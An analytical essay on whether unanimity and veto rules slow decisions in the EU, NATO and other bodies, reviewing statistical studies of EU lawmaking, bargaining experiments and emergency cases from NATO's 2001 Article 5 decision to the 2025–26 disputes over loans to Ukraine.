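Even where EU foreign policy allows majority voting, a government can prevent a vote by citing vital reasons of national policy. The EU's foreign policy chief then looks for a version that government can accept. If none is found, a qualified majority can refer the matter to the national leaders, who decide unanimously. Tsebelis (2013), in *Bridging Qualified Majority and Unanimity Decision-Making in the EU*, expects such searches to produce vaguer or narrower decisions. Drafts of foreign policy decisions were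 not public, so he examined 248 amendments to seven EU laws. When ministers had to be unanimous to change a proposal that needed only a qualified majority to pass, about 52% of the amendments loosened it, for example by adding exceptions or delaying its start. Under a procedure that did not raise the threshold to unanimity for changes, the figure was 40%. The difference is modest, and the three laws in the first group dealt with hens, beef and milk, so this is thin evidence about sanctions or emergencies.

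In an emergency, the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), the euro countries' rescue fund, removes most members' vetoes, including Finland's, but keeps those of its largest contributors. It normally grants a loan only if no member votes against it. If the European Commission and the European Central Bank both conclude that failing to act urgently would threaten the euro area's economic and financial sustainability, 85% of the votes cast are enough. Votes depend on how much capital each country has committed, and Germany, France and Italy each have more than 15%, so each can still block a loan alone. This fits the argument that only indispensable states need a veto. But the default is still no loan until a vote succeeds. The Commission and the central bank also each gain a kind of veto, because either can decline to call the situation urgent.

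Amending the EU's own treaties requires every member's agreement, and in December 2011 Britain refused to give it. The other governments instead drafted the Fiscal Compact, a separate 2012 treaty on stricter budget rules that could take effect without all of them. Kreilinger (2012) shows that the number of euro countries that had to ratify it rose from 9 to 15 between drafts and ended at 12, with a start date of 1 January 2013. Since there were 17 euro countries, six would have had to stay out to stop the treaty, and a single government that refused would only have been left out of it.

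Twenty-five of the 27 EU governments agreed to the Fiscal Compact at the end of January 2012, after only a couple of months of negotiations. *Italy and the Fiscal Compact* quotes Tsebelis and Hahm (2014), who called this "an unprecedented achievement" by EU standards. Ratification was slower. *The Stability Treaty* (Peers 2012) counted eight ratifications by mid-September, only five of them from euro countries, but the treaty still took effect on the planned date. Governments had a financial reason to ratify, because from March 2013 the European Stability Mechanism would lend only to countries that had done so.

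The ratification clause can't explain all of the speed. A debt crisis was threatening the euro, and France and Germany had settled the main points between them. France's president, Nicolas Sarkozy, later defended such leadership, saying that Europe could not work if "26 countries have to wait for the agreement of a 27th". The Czech prime minister, Petr Nečas, who kept his country out, complained that he had seen the final text only five minutes before he had to decide on it.

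Governments that joined still obtained changes to the treaty after losing their individual vetoes. The first two drafts required countries to put the budget rule into their constitutions or equivalent law. Later drafts said only "preferably constitutional", because Ireland and Denmark would have had to hold referendums on constitutional amendments. Ireland held a referendum anyway, in May 2012, before ratifying the treaty. Italy had the word "debt" removed from a clause on countries that broke the rules. Tsebelis calls this method elimination, because negotiators drop the disputed point instead of compromising on it or offering something in return. The governments probably kept this influence because the treaty would have meant little without large countries such as Italy.

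### When a state can act alone

A veto is also weaker when somebody can act without the council's approval. The political scientist Erik Voeten modelled this for the UN Security Council in a 2001 article. If a powerful state can credibly act with its allies when the council refuses, the other veto holders must compare a proposal with what that state would do anyway. They may then accept a compromise they would have blocked if the alternative were inaction.

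Suppose that, on the earlier scale of how much risk a policy leaves in place, Corvia's ideal point is 1, Belmark's is 4 and Arland's is 7. The status quo is 6, so under unanimity nothing can change. Corvia could block all internet traffic from Belmark's data centres, which would move the outcome to 2 but disrupt Corvia's own economy. If that disruption is as bad for Corvia as moving a further 1.5 steps from its ideal point, Corvia would prefer any joint policy stricter than 3.5 to the blockade. Arland and Belmark would both prefer a policy slightly looser than 2 to the blockade. The three can now agree on anything between 2 and 3.5, although nobody has given up a veto.

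The threat has to be believable. If Corvia lost more than four steps by blocking the traffic, it would be better off with the status quo, and Arland could safely ignore the threat. If Corvia lost nothing, it would have no reason to compromise and would act alone. An outside option therefore helps a council most when the member using it would lose something, but less than it would under the status quo.

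A workaround also has to hurt whoever is blocking the decision. In 2020 a group of WTO members including China, Brazil and the EU set up an interim arrangement in which arbitrators hear appeals between members of the group, so their disputes with each other can again end in a final ruling. Okonjo-Iweala has urged Indonesia to join. The arrangement has not persuaded the United States to stop blocking appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body. The United States is outside the group and can still appeal rulings to that body, which has no members to hear the appeals.

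Opponents of a decision can have outside options too. The United States threatened tariffs and sanctions over the shipping framework, which put pressure on governments it could not outvote. Small island states wanted a stronger framework, and Tuvalu's foreign minister, Simon Kofe, has spoken of going to the International Court of Justice. But governments can ignore the threat of a lawsuit much more easily than the threat of tariffs on their exports.

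## How much delay unanimity adds in ordinary decisions

Changing a default or letting a smaller group go ahead has drawbacks, so it matters how much delay unanimity adds. The EU is the best place to measure this because the same ministers decide some matters unanimously and others by qualified majority, and officials record the dates of proposals and decisions. Researchers have studied thousands of these decisions and still disagree. Some find that unanimity makes a law take nearly five times as long, while others find no difference for recent laws.

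### Proposals that are still waiting

In 1990 Sloot and Verschuren reported that the voting rule had no effect on how fast the EU passed laws. They used ordinary regression, which needs a finishing date for every case, so they had to exclude proposals that ministers had not yet decided. Schulz and König suggest that this may be why they found no effect. If unanimity leaves more proposals undecided, a study of finished laws misses the cases it delayed most.

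Later researchers used survival analysis, which *Temporal Change and the Process of European Union Decision-Making* (Zorn, 2007) traces to biostatistics and the life tables of actuaries. A medical researcher doesn't know when a living patient will die, but knows that the patient survived at least until the study ended. Similarly, a proposal still undecided after 400 days counts as taking more than 400 days, and statisticians call such a case censored.

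Suppose the Commission makes 100 proposals and 40 become law within a year. The study ends when 20 of the other 60 are only a year old. Researchers can follow the remaining 40 for a second year, in which 10 of them, or a quarter, become law. The estimated share still waiting after two years is 60% × 75%, or 45%. Dropping the 20 recent proposals would leave 30 waiting out of 80, or 37.5%, and make the ministers look faster than they were.

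Some of the EU studies estimate how a voting rule changes the time to adoption. Others estimate how it changes the adoption rate, which is the chance that a pending proposal becomes law in the next short period. If the rate stayed constant as a proposal aged, doubling it would halve the expected time. In practice the rate rises and falls, so there is no simple way to convert a percentage change in the rate into a percentage change in the time, or the reverse.

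### Directives from 1974 to 1995

In 1966, after France had boycotted ministers' meetings for half a year, the six member states signed the Luxembourg Compromise. Under it, ministers would try to reach unanimous agreement when a member's very important interests were at stake, even where the treaty allowed a majority vote. Most scholars believed this gave every government a veto in practice until a treaty reform, the Single European Act, took effect in 1987. If they were right, the formal voting rule should have made no difference to the speed of decisions in the 1970s.

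Golub tested this in 1999 with 1,262 directives the Commission proposed between 1974 and 1995. (A directive sets a goal that each country must then write into its own law.) By the end of 1996, ministers had adopted 1,006 of them, 135 were still pending, and the Commission had withdrawn 121. Golub left out the withdrawn proposals and fitted a survival model to the other 1,141.

In this model, a feature with coefficient *b* multiplies the time to adoption by *e*^*b*. The coefficient for majority voting was −1.36, and *e*^−1.36 is about 0.26, so directives under majority voting took about 26% as long to adopt as those under unanimity. This estimate applies to 1974–79, when majority voting was supposedly not used in practice.

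The saving from majority voting almost disappeared for directives proposed from 1979 onwards. Golub estimated an extra coefficient of 1.22 for those under majority voting. Adding it to −1.36 gives −0.14, and *e*^−0.14 is about 0.87, so the saving was about 13%. That figure is uncertain because it combines two coefficients with standard errors of 0.21 and 0.33.

Golub attributes the change to growing disagreement after Margaret Thatcher took office in Britain and began a long fight over the EU's budget. König's objection that a variable marking a period cannot show what governments wanted still applies. But something other than a rule change made ministers much slower in 1979. They had also sped up without a rule change between 1974 and 1978, when the median time to adoption fell from 1,177 days to 236.

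The 1987 reform moved many subjects from unanimity to majority voting, and by 1988 more than 80% of new directives came under a majority rule, but directives did not pass faster. The same reform gave the European Parliament a second reading of many proposals through the cooperation procedure, and Golub found that this more than doubled the time to adoption. The table applies the coefficients to an imaginary directive that would have taken 1,000 days under unanimity in the 1970s. It holds the backlog of other proposals constant and ignores effects that were not statistically significant.

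| Period | Unanimity | Majority voting | Majority voting with a second reading in Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–79 | 1,000 days | 257 days | did not exist |
| After 1979 | 1,376 days | 1,196 days | 2,951 days (from 1987) |

A directive that national governments could no longer veto from 1987 might have taken about twice as long as before, because a second institution now had to consider it properly. The time a reform saves by removing a veto depends on what else it adds to the procedure.

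The entry of Greece in 1981, and of Spain and Portugal in 1986, made no significant difference to the speed of either unanimous or majority decisions. That fits the absorption rule if the newcomers' positions lay between those of existing members. Golub similarly suggests that requiring countries to accept the EU's existing laws before they join tends to keep out governments with very different aims.

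### Every kind of binding law

Directives made up less than a fifth of the EU's laws. Schulz and König therefore added regulations, which apply directly in every country, and decisions, which bind only those they address. They studied 5,183 proposals from 1984 to 1994, of which ministers had decided 3,708 by December 1995. The median time was 156 days, but a few took far longer, including a proposal on exemptions from value-added tax that waited 3,626 days, almost ten years.

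They estimated a coefficient of 1.574 for the voting rule. Since *e*^1.574 is about 4.8, a proposal that would take 100 days under majority voting would take about 483 under unanimity. Majority voting therefore saved 79% of the time, compared with the 13% that Golub found for directives in overlapping years. The voting rule had the largest effect in the model, ahead of Parliament's role, which made proposals last nearly four times as long.

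A difference of that size doesn't require hard bargaining. In the earlier example of 27 governments that each took two days on average to clear a text, waiting for all of them took about five times as long as waiting for the first 15. The match with Schulz and König's estimate is a coincidence, but most EU laws are routine enough for this kind of waiting to matter. According to König's 2008 article, only 1,266 of 8,475 proposals between 1984 and early 2003 reached ministers as items for discussion. Ministers approved the other 85% in batches without debate.

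For about the first 300 days of a proposal's wait, its chance of a decision was much higher under a majority rule than under unanimity. After that, the chances were about the same under either rule. One explanation is that a majority rule gets easy proposals through quickly but does little to help those that many governments dislike.

But the rates could also converge even if majority voting kept speeding up decisions. By day 300, ministers have already passed most of the easy proposals that needed only a majority, so the ones left are unusually difficult. More of the easy proposals that need unanimity are still waiting, which raises that group's rate. The plot that Schulz and König used for this comparison did not separate proposals by subject or type of law, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

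### The argument over methods

Golub (2007), in *Survival Analysis and European Union Decision-making*, argued that four earlier studies of EU decision speed had methodological problems that made their conclusions unreliable. One problem was that the earlier models specified in advance how a proposal's chances of adoption would change as it aged, whereas the Cox model, which Golub preferred, leaves that open. Another was that treaty reforms changed the voting rule for some proposals while they were still pending.

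Golub applied the Cox model to 1,669 directives from 1968 to 1998. Majority voting again made decisions faster, and giving Parliament more power made them slower. Extreme differences between governments also caused delay. The arrival of new members appeared to speed decisions up, whereas the 1999 study had found no effect.

The results changed again within months, when Golub and Steunenberg (2007) reanalysed the data in *How Time Affects EU Decision-Making* and allowed the effects to vary as a proposal aged. For the first eight months, Parliament's second reading added more time than majority voting saved. The two effects cancelled out for the next eight months, and after sixteen months majority voting saved more time than the second reading added. Thatcher's government, which had seemed to slow the adoption of laws, now seemed to have sped it up. Golub and Steunenberg attributed this to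 a change in Thatcher's views after the Fontainebleau summit in June 1984.

König was unconvinced, because König's estimates of the British government's position, based on party programmes, show clear shifts in 1979 and 1997 but hardly any in 1984. König also rejected the argument that researchers should study directives because those were the controversial laws. Between 1987 and 1993, ministers discussed 27% of directives and 16% of regulations, but between 1995 and 1999 they discussed 10% of directives and 17% of regulations. Studying only directives also leaves out nearly everything the EU does on fisheries and trade.

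It is better to measure disagreement directly, as König (2007) did in *Divergence or convergence?* for the Commission's 9,131 proposals from 1984 to 1999. Decisions generally took longer when governments' positions were further apart, but majority voting still made them faster. This is fairly good evidence that the voting rule itself affects speed, although the study inferred governments' positions from party programmes, which are a crude guide to what a government wants from a particular regulation.

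Both sides found that majority voting speeds up decisions and that involving Parliament slows them down. They disagree about the size of these effects, when they occur, and almost everything else in the models.

### A second look at the 1970s

Government leaders meeting in Paris in December 1974 agreed to stop requiring unanimous consent on every question. If the Luxembourg Compromise really had disabled majority voting, proposals under a majority rule should have passed faster afterwards. Golub and Ovádek (2024), in *Informal procedures, institutional change, and EU decision-making*, tested this on 1,616 proposals from 1973 to 1976, which they followed until the start of 1981. This time the sample included regulations and decisions as well as directives.

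They found no significant change after the summit, apparently because majority voting had already been working before then. In their main model, majority voting multiplied the adoption rate by *e*^(−0.343 + 0.196 ln *t*), where *t* is the number of days since the proposal. This made the rate nearly 30% higher at three weeks, 70% higher at three months and 125% higher at a year.

In Schulz and König's data, by contrast, the advantage faded with time. The mix of laws may explain why it grew here. When Golub and Ovádek analysed each type of law separately, the effect of majority voting did not depend on how long a proposal had been waiting. Before the summit, majority voting raised the adoption rate by 43% for regulations and by about 400% for directives. Regulations tend to pass early, so the proposals still waiting after a year include a larger share of directives, for which the voting rule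 matters most.

In one of their cases, from April 1975, the Commission proposed suspending tariffs on a long list of farm and fish products, on a legal basis that allowed majority voting. Ireland objected to including several of the fish products. A Commission official wrote at the time that Ireland was in "a minority of one" and that the prospect of a vote had helped bring about agreement. Ireland gave way on fresh salmon and crawfish tails but held out on mackerel and herring.

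The ministers adopted the law after 63 days, with higher tariffs on mackerel and herring than the Commission wanted. They also changed its legal basis to one that required unanimity. They made the same change in 19 of the 21 farm tariff cases where the Commission had proposed majority voting. Golub and Ovádek classify a law by the rule the Commission proposed, so some of their "majority" laws passed unanimously. If that slowed those laws, the true effect of majority voting is larger than they estimate.

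The study weakens the idea that informal consensus makes the formal voting rule irrelevant, at least for that decade. Before the 1974 summit, the Commission could name only five proposals subject to majority voting that governments were improperly blocking with threats of a veto. Consensus may still have caused delay later. In Golub's 1999 study, decisions under majority voting took 91% longer after the Maastricht Treaty of 1993. Golub interpreted this as a new "veto culture", though the statistical evidence for it was weak.

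### No effect after 2004?

Kaveshnikov and Domanov (2022), in *Factors behind legislative duration in the European Union*, studied 1,124 directives from 1990 to 2019 and found that after 2004 the voting rule no longer affected how long directives took to pass. The ten countries that joined the EU in 2004 did not significantly slow lawmaking. Of the enlargements in the period, only the one in 1995, when Austria, Finland and Sweden joined, had a delaying effect.

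This is the strongest published evidence against the view that unanimity is slow, but it has an important weakness because Kaveshnikov and Domanov included only directives that the EU had adopted. A tax proposal that one government has blocked for a decade does not appear in their data. Sloot and Verschuren had the same problem thirty years earlier and got the same result.

Parliament now shares power over most laws that ministers pass by majority, and it has a smaller role in many of those that need unanimity. The time ministers save by using majority votes may now be lost in negotiations with Parliament. Kaveshnikov and Domanov find that a 2007 agreement on how the two institutions should negotiate sped up lawmaking more than most treaty reforms did, which suggests that much of the delay came from those negotiations.

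In a university thesis using Cox models on another dataset, Hobmaier finds instead that majority voting handles both simple and complex proposals better than unanimity. Procedures that give Parliament a smaller role also do better, and conflict among ministers strongly affects duration. The evidence for recent decades is therefore mixed, and "no effect after 2004" is best read as a finding about directives that passed.

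### Harder subjects under the harder rule

In all of these studies, the effect of unanimity is hard to separate from the effect of the subject, because governments chose to require unanimity for the sensitive subjects. No statistical model fully removes this problem. Suppose that routine proposals take 60 days and sensitive ones 400, whatever the voting rule. If 90% of majority proposals are routine but only 30% of unanimity proposals are, the averages are 94 days under majority voting and 298 under unanimity, so unanimity would seem to triple the time even though it had no effect.

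Schulz and König reduce this problem by comparing proposals within the same broad policy area, which Golub's 1999 study did not do. But a single area such as agriculture includes both annual price updates and fundamental subsidy reform. Golub had left out regulations partly because ministers often adopted them in large routine bundles. A sample full of such bundles probably exaggerates the effect of the voting rule, which may account for much of the gap between 79% and 13%.

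Other kinds of selection make unanimity look faster than it is. The Commission tends not to propose what a government is sure to veto, so the worst cases never enter the data. It also withdraws some proposals that stall. Golub left out 121 of these, nearly a tenth of the total. If the Commission withdraws proposals more often under unanimity, leaving them out hides some of the delay. Bressanelli and colleagues left 260 withdrawn or rejected proposals out of their study of more recent laws, then repeated the analysis counting them as never adopted and got very similar results. But they were not comparing voting rules, so their check doesn't show whether the omission hides delay under unanimity.

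### Bargaining in the laboratory

An experiment can avoid the selection problem by giving different groups the same task and changing only the voting rule. In *Decision Costs in Legislative Bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2013), groups of three divided a sum of money. One member proposed a division and the group voted on it. If the proposal failed, the sum shrank and the group tried again, so delay cost everybody money.

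Groups that needed unanimity took longer to agree because more people had to accept each proposal and each person was more likely to reject an offer. As a hypothetical example, suppose each member of a three-person group accepts an offer 90% of the time. The first proposal fails 10% of the time under majority rule, where the proposer needs one other vote, and 19% of the time under unanimity, where the proposer needs both. If unanimity also makes members accept only 80% of offers, the failure rate rises to 36%.

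People can be pickier under unanimity because, as in Eraslan and Merlo's example, the others can leave them out of the next deal only under majority rule. Standard models still predict immediate agreement under both rules, so laboratory results support Buchanan and Tullock's older argument about decision costs better than they support the later formal models.

In a later experiment, Miller and Vanberg compared groups of three and seven and found that first proposals failed more often both in larger groups and under unanimity. If each person still accepted 90% of offers, a proposal that needed six other votes would fail 47% of the time. The EU studies found little sign that more members meant slower decisions. Governments negotiate for weeks before voting, while participants in these experiments voted on whatever offer appeared.

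In *Veto Power in Committees*, Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010) compared three-person committees that decided by majority with others in which one member also had a veto. The committees with a veto player took longer to reach agreement. The veto player gained a stronger position as proposer, and members without a veto were much more willing to compromise than the veto player. A council with a few permanent veto holders may therefore be slow mainly because of how those few behave.

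Agranov and Tergiman let bargainers exchange messages before anyone made a proposal. Under majority rule, this helped the proposer, because members who feared being left out offered to accept less. Under unanimity nobody could be left out, and in *Communication in Bargaining Games with Unanimity* (2019) they report that talking led to more equal shares and less delay. Some of the delay in the other experiments may therefore have occurred because the bargainers couldn't talk to each other, as governments can.

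These experiments provide the clearest evidence that a unanimity rule can itself cause delay. They are much weaker evidence of how long the delay would last outside the laboratory, because participants lose only a little money and a few minutes when a round fails, and they don't have to consult a parliament or explain a concession to voters.

### From months to days

Ordinary lawmaking is also a doubtful guide to urgent decisions because it is slow under any rule. Bressanelli and colleagues studied laws that ministers and Parliament passed together between 1999 and 2024, and these took 639 days on average. Laws that responded to a crisis moved faster. Since the end of 2009, crisis-related proposals less than eight months old have become law at about five times the rate of others, after adjusting for complexity and other differences.

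That is as large as most of the effects found for the voting rule. Bressanelli and colleagues expected pressure from national leaders to explain it, but crisis laws moved faster whether or not the leaders had named them as priorities. Perhaps everyone involved already felt the urgency. Even so, the two packages of economic governance laws that the EU passed during the eurozone crisis took 405 and 545 days.

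Schulz and König's ratio may not hold in an emergency, because it reflects several causes of delay that would not all shrink together. Officials can check a text in hours if ministers tell them to, and crisis proposals seldom wait behind routine business, but a holdout may have no reason to hurry. For a decision that would take two days by majority, the ratio gives almost ten days by unanimity, which is at least more plausible than adding the 383 extra days from the 100-day example.

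The data also leave out the decisions that would be most informative. Golub's data on directives include no foreign policy decisions, such as sanctions. Bressanelli and colleagues had to leave out laws that ministers passed without Parliament under Article 122, the economic emergency provision that the EU later used to keep Russia's assets frozen. There were only 14 such measures between 2019 and 2024, too few for the kind of analysis that produced the estimates for ordinary laws.

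## What happened in emergencies

Evidence on emergencies has to come from individual cases. The table shows the number of days from proposal to decision in each case. The last column lists those who mainly suffered from the delay, and they seldom held a veto.

| Case | Event | Proposal | Decision | Who could block it | Who bore the cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO invokes Article 5 | 11 September 2001 | 12 September, morning | 12 September, evening (same day) | any of 19 members | the United States |
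| First EU sanctions after Russia's invasion | 24 February 2022 | 24 February | 24 February (same day) | any of 27 members | Ukraine |
| EU ban on Russian oil | 24 February 2022 | 4 May 2022 | 3 June 2022 (30 days) | any of 27 members | Ukraine |
| NATO planning to defend Turkey | build-up to the Iraq war | January 2003 | 16 February 2003 (three to four weeks) | any of 19 members, later any of 18 | Turkey |
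| EU sanctions on Belarus | 9 August 2020 | 14 August 2020 | 2 October 2020 (49 days) | any of 27 members | Belarusian protesters |
| EU loan of €90 billion to Ukraine | Ukraine's funding gap for 2026–27 | 19 December 2025 | 23 April 2026 (125 days) | any of 27 members | Ukraine |
| First EU cyber sanctions | May and June 2017 | no public date | 30 July 2020 | any member | targets of further attacks |
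| Security Council action on Syria | March 2011 | autumn 2011 | none (veto on 4 October 2011) | five permanent members | Syrians |
| WHO declares an Ebola emergency | March 2014 | 6 August 2014 | 8 August 2014 (two days) | no government | people in West Africa |

### NATO in 2001 and 2003

NATO decides by consensus, and in 2001 it had 19 members. It had hardly discussed terrorism before the attacks of 11 September, and no government had sent instructions when NATO staff began drafting a response that evening. Buckley (2006), who helped draft it, describes how they proposed to invoke Article 5, the treaty clause under which an attack on one ally counts as an attack on all. Nobody had yet established who was behind the attacks, so the draft applied Article 5 only "if it is determined that this attack was directed from abroad". The drafters also borrowed wording from a 1999 summit, because governments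 find it easier to accept language they have accepted before.

At about 7:30 the next morning Buckley gave the draft to NATO's secretary general, Lord Robertson, who sent it to Washington first. President Bush had signalled support by the time the ambassadors met. Almost all of them were ready to approve the text, but a few wanted to know whether each country would still decide for itself what help to give, and whether joint military action would need a further decision. Robertson adjourned the meeting, NATO's legal adviser wrote a memo answering yes to both questions, and the ambassadors agreed unanimously. NATO issued the statement, almost unchanged, less than 16 hours after the draft left Buckley's office.

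The allies could decide quickly partly because they approved only a principle and kept their vetoes over everything that might follow from it. Michel, in *NATO Decisionmaking*, calls the immediate operational effect negligible, though the statement mattered politically. On 2 October an American official briefed the allies on the evidence against al-Qaeda, and NATO treated the condition as met (NATO (2001)). Two days later, 22 days after their original decision, the allies agreed to eight measures that the United States had asked for, including five radar aircraft to help guard American airspace. Nothing suggests that a veto caused the gap. The consensus rule did block a smaller step later that year, when one ally stopped NATO from even planning support for humanitarian relief in Afghanistan.

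In January 2003 the United States asked NATO to plan for the defence of Turkey in case Iraq attacked it during the coming war. Sixteen members were in favour, but Belgium, France and Germany argued that planning while UN inspectors were still at work in Iraq would imply that war was inevitable. Michel dates the first suggestion of this planning to late January, while the broadcaster RFE/RL (2003) reported on 16 February that the objectors had held out for a month.

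On 6 February Robertson put the decision under a silence procedure that ran until 10 February, and the three governments broke it by objecting. Turkey then formally asked for consultations. According to the chronology in NATO's *Consultations on measures to protect Turkey* (2003), one of the Council meetings that followed lasted twenty minutes. On 16 February the allies moved the question to the Defence Planning Committee, where France had no seat because it had left NATO's military structure in 1966. By then Germany was willing to help Turkey, and Belgium, the only remaining holdout, gave way after 13 hours of talks. Three days later the committee ordered the deployment.

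A silence procedure puts more pressure on one objector than on three. The US Congressional Research Service's *NATO's Decision-Making Procedure* (2004) notes that a government may drop its opposition to avoid being the only one to send a formal letter. In February 2003, Belgium was willing to object alongside other allies but not alone. The change of committee could bypass only France, because every other ally sat on both bodies.

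This delay did mostly political damage. The war began on 20 March, a month after the deployment order, and Iraq did not attack Turkey. The Americans had also asked allies to replace US troops in the Balkans, but the request had shrunk by 16 February, and that day's decision covered only radar aircraft, missile defences and protection against chemical and biological weapons. In May the US Senate recommended that NATO discuss its consensus rule, though Michel notes that the allies could change the rule only by consensus.

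NATO was slow to go to war over Kosovo in 1999, but it made decisions faster once the war was under way. The Congressional Research Service reports that the allies postponed military action for several days while civilians were dying, and that officials involved thought consensus was worth the wait. About 95% of the Greek public opposed the war. Greece's government let it go ahead by staying silent, and Michel doubts that it could have done so if the ambassadors had been required to vote by a show of hands. Before the bombing, the allies agreed on three phases of targets and authorised the secretary general to start, suspend or end the first phase. During the campaign they usually answered requests within 48 hours. They still had to agree before moving to a harsher phase, and the American and British governments did more than France to hold back attacks on the more sensitive targets.

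### Belarus and Russia

On 9 August 2020 Alexander Lukashenko claimed to have won a sixth term as president of Belarus, and police attacked protesters. EU foreign ministers announced on 14 August that they would sanction those responsible. Some governments wanted Lukashenko on the list, while France, Germany and Italy preferred to leave him off and keep a channel open to him. On 21 September, with the list ready, Cyprus refused to sign. It did not object to the names, but it wanted the EU to sanction Turkey at the same time for drilling for gas in the eastern Mediterranean.

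Cyprus agreed on 2 October, after the other leaders declared their support for it and warned Turkey of punitive measures if the drilling continued. Fiott and Tercovich (2023), in *Qualified majority voting in EU foreign policy*, a study for the European Parliament, treat this as a clear case of one dispute holding up another. But only 11 of the 49 days came after Cyprus refused on 21 September, so a majority vote that day would have saved just those 11. The EU spent the other 38 choosing names and, presumably, trying to win Cyprus over in private.

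The delay also held up Britain and other partners outside the EU, which had coordinated their sanctions with it and waited until 29 September before going ahead without it. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had already imposed their own sanctions on 31 August. Critics whom Fiott and Tercovich cite think the wait gave Lukashenko time to recover the initiative, though it is hard to believe that travel bans on a few dozen officials would have stopped the crackdown in September.

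The same council under the same rule agreed to broad sanctions on Russia on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine. It agreed to a second package three days later and a third on 2 March. The next five took longer, with gaps of 13, 24, 56, 48 and 77 days. The EU spaced out its sanctions partly to keep some pressure in reserve, so these gaps do not measure decision delay. The sixth package, which contained the oil ban, has a clear starting date. The European Commission proposed it on 4 May, and governments adopted it on 3 June. Hungary held out until the others exempted pipeline oil, and also had the head of the Russian Orthodox Church removed from the sanctions list.

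Several things helped governments agree quickly in February. They had had months of warnings about an invasion, and the Commission and the member states' ambassadors pushed the texts through with little consultation at lower levels. The Commission negotiated with governments one at a time, which left them fewer chances to trade favours. The packages also omitted what would have hurt particular members most, and a council can evidently be very quick when it leaves such measures for later. Belgium protected its diamond trade, for example, and Bulgaria and France protected nuclear energy.

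### The Parliament's study

Fiott and Tercovich used 20 interviews and a workshop to examine what majority voting would have changed in four cases. Besides Belarus and Russia, they looked at the EU's 2008 mission to Kosovo, which went ahead because Cyprus abstained, and a statement on Hong Kong that Hungary vetoed in May 2021. They conclude that unanimity does not have to slow the EU down, but that when a government threatens or uses a veto, speed suffers most.

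In the Hong Kong case, Hungary's veto blocked only a declaration. Ten months earlier, the EU had restricted exports of equipment that police could use against protesters. Officials told the researchers that Hungary was partly showing its anger at the Commission, which was scrutinising Hungary's respect for the rule of law and had not yet approved its share of the EU's recovery money. Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, responded to complaints about speed by saying that the EU had issued many such declarations without effect. His argument was self-serving, but he was right that the declarations had not changed China's course.

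The main conclusion is sound, if not very surprising. The study also credits unanimity with ensuring speed against Russia, but if all 27 governments wanted sanctions on 24 February, a majority vote would have passed them just as fast, so the speed came from their agreement rather than from the rule requiring it. Fiott and Tercovich argue more convincingly that, once adopted, a unanimous policy carries more weight abroad and is harder for a rival to undermine, because no government can say that the others outvoted it.

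### Paying for Ukraine

The EU's disputes since late 2025 show how much a council can do by working around its vetoes. In December 2025 Ukraine needed new funding to avoid running out of money in the spring, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Seven things to know about the EU’s €90bn loan to Ukraine*. The EU had just used Article 122 to keep Russia's central bank assets frozen without unanimous renewals. Many governments hoped to lend Ukraine money against those assets, but Belgium, which holds most of them, refused because it feared Russian retaliation and legal claims. Belgium, Bulgaria, Italy and Malta had voted for the freeze but said their votes did not settle how the EU might use the assets (Respekt's *EU zmrazila ruská aktiva na neurčito, Maďarsko a Slovensko byly proti*).

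On 19 December the leaders chose to borrow €90 billion on the markets instead. The Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia did not want to pay, so the EU's lawyers turned to "enhanced cooperation", a treaty procedure that lets a group of members go ahead without the rest. Twenty-four governments would pay the interest and the other three would be exempt.

The loan still needed one unanimous decision by the 27 member states, an amendment to the EU's budget rules. Orbán vetoed it in February 2026 during the dispute over the halted Druzhba oil pipeline (LiFO's *Η ΕΕ ενέκρινε το δάνειο ύψους 90 δισ. ευρώ στην Ουκρανία* (2026)). The dispute also delayed sanctions that the EU had meant to adopt on 24 February, the fourth anniversary of the invasion, according to HotNews.ro's *Ungaria renunță la veto, iar UE face un pas major*. Orbán lost the Hungarian election on 12 April. Ukraine announced on 21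 April that the pipeline was working again, and two days later the EU approved the loan.

We can't tell from these dates whether the election or the oil ended the veto. Orbán had made the pipeline a campaign theme, so losing the election left him less to gain by refusing, and the repair gave him what he had asked for. The first payment, of €3.2 billion, came on 25 June (Euronews, *Ukraine gets €3.2 billion from EU support loan, von der Leyen says*, 2026). That was 63 days after approval, about as long as the veto had lasted.

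In June, Hungary's new government dropped a separate block on €6.6 billion of defence support. Officials still had to prepare the legal framework before governments could give final approval (Zavadska, 2026, *Budapest Lifts Block on Ukraine Aid*).

Hungary's change of leader did not end the problem. On 18 November 2026 the Commission proposed a further €45 billion for 2027, and at a summit on 26 and 27 November, 24 of the 27 leaders supported it. That was enough to approve the loan, but the budget guarantee behind it again required unanimity. The Straits Times' *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall* (2026) gives the three holdouts' reasons. Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, says Ukraine will never repay the money. The Czech prime minister, Andrej Babiš, wants back €3.2 billion that his country stands to lose in the EU's next long-term budget. Péter Magyar, who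 succeeded Orbán and is much friendlier to Ukraine, says Hungary cannot afford to contribute.

The immediate obstacle, however, was Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz. He refused to let only 23 or 24 countries pay again and threatened to block the long-term budget unless all 27 shared the cost, according to World Journal's *援烏450億貸款談判14小時破局 德施壓27國分攤挨批「勒索」*. Fico called this blackmail. Bulgaria offered to help pay for schools and hospitals but not for weapons. After about 14 hours of talks, the leaders postponed the decision until 17 and 18 December.

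The exemption that rescued the first loan made the second harder because it let three governments benefit from a joint policy without paying, which the largest contributor no longer accepted. The frozen Russian assets could in principle spare everyone the expense, but the EU's ambassador to Ukraine, Katarína Mathernová, said that bringing them into the budget talks "would make the discussion impossible" (Shandra (2026), in *EU ambassador says Russia's frozen assets will stay off the table*). Keeping disputes separate can protect a negotiation, but here it also left the leaders with fewer ways to pay.

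### When the delay comes before the vote

Guinea reported an Ebola outbreak in March 2014, but the WHO did not declare an international emergency until 8 August, when the disease had killed more than 900 people. No government can veto such a declaration. The director-general, Margaret Chan, convened the expert committee on 6 August and acted on its advice two days later, so nearly all of the four-and-a-half-month delay came before the formal procedure began.

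Emails that the Associated Press published in 2015 show that WHO officials discussed declaring an international emergency over Ebola in June 2014 and worried about angering the affected countries and harming their economies. The WHO had the legal power to declare one in March, and those governments had no vote. But the WHO needed their cooperation, and it behaved as if they might object.

The first EU cyber sanctions took even longer. The WannaCry attack disabled computers in British hospitals and elsewhere in May 2017, and NotPetya hit companies around the world the following month. The EU sanctioned six people and three organisations for these and other attacks on 30 July 2020, 1,175 days after WannaCry. It had no legal framework for cyber sanctions for the first 735 of those days. Adopting one in May 2019 also required unanimity.

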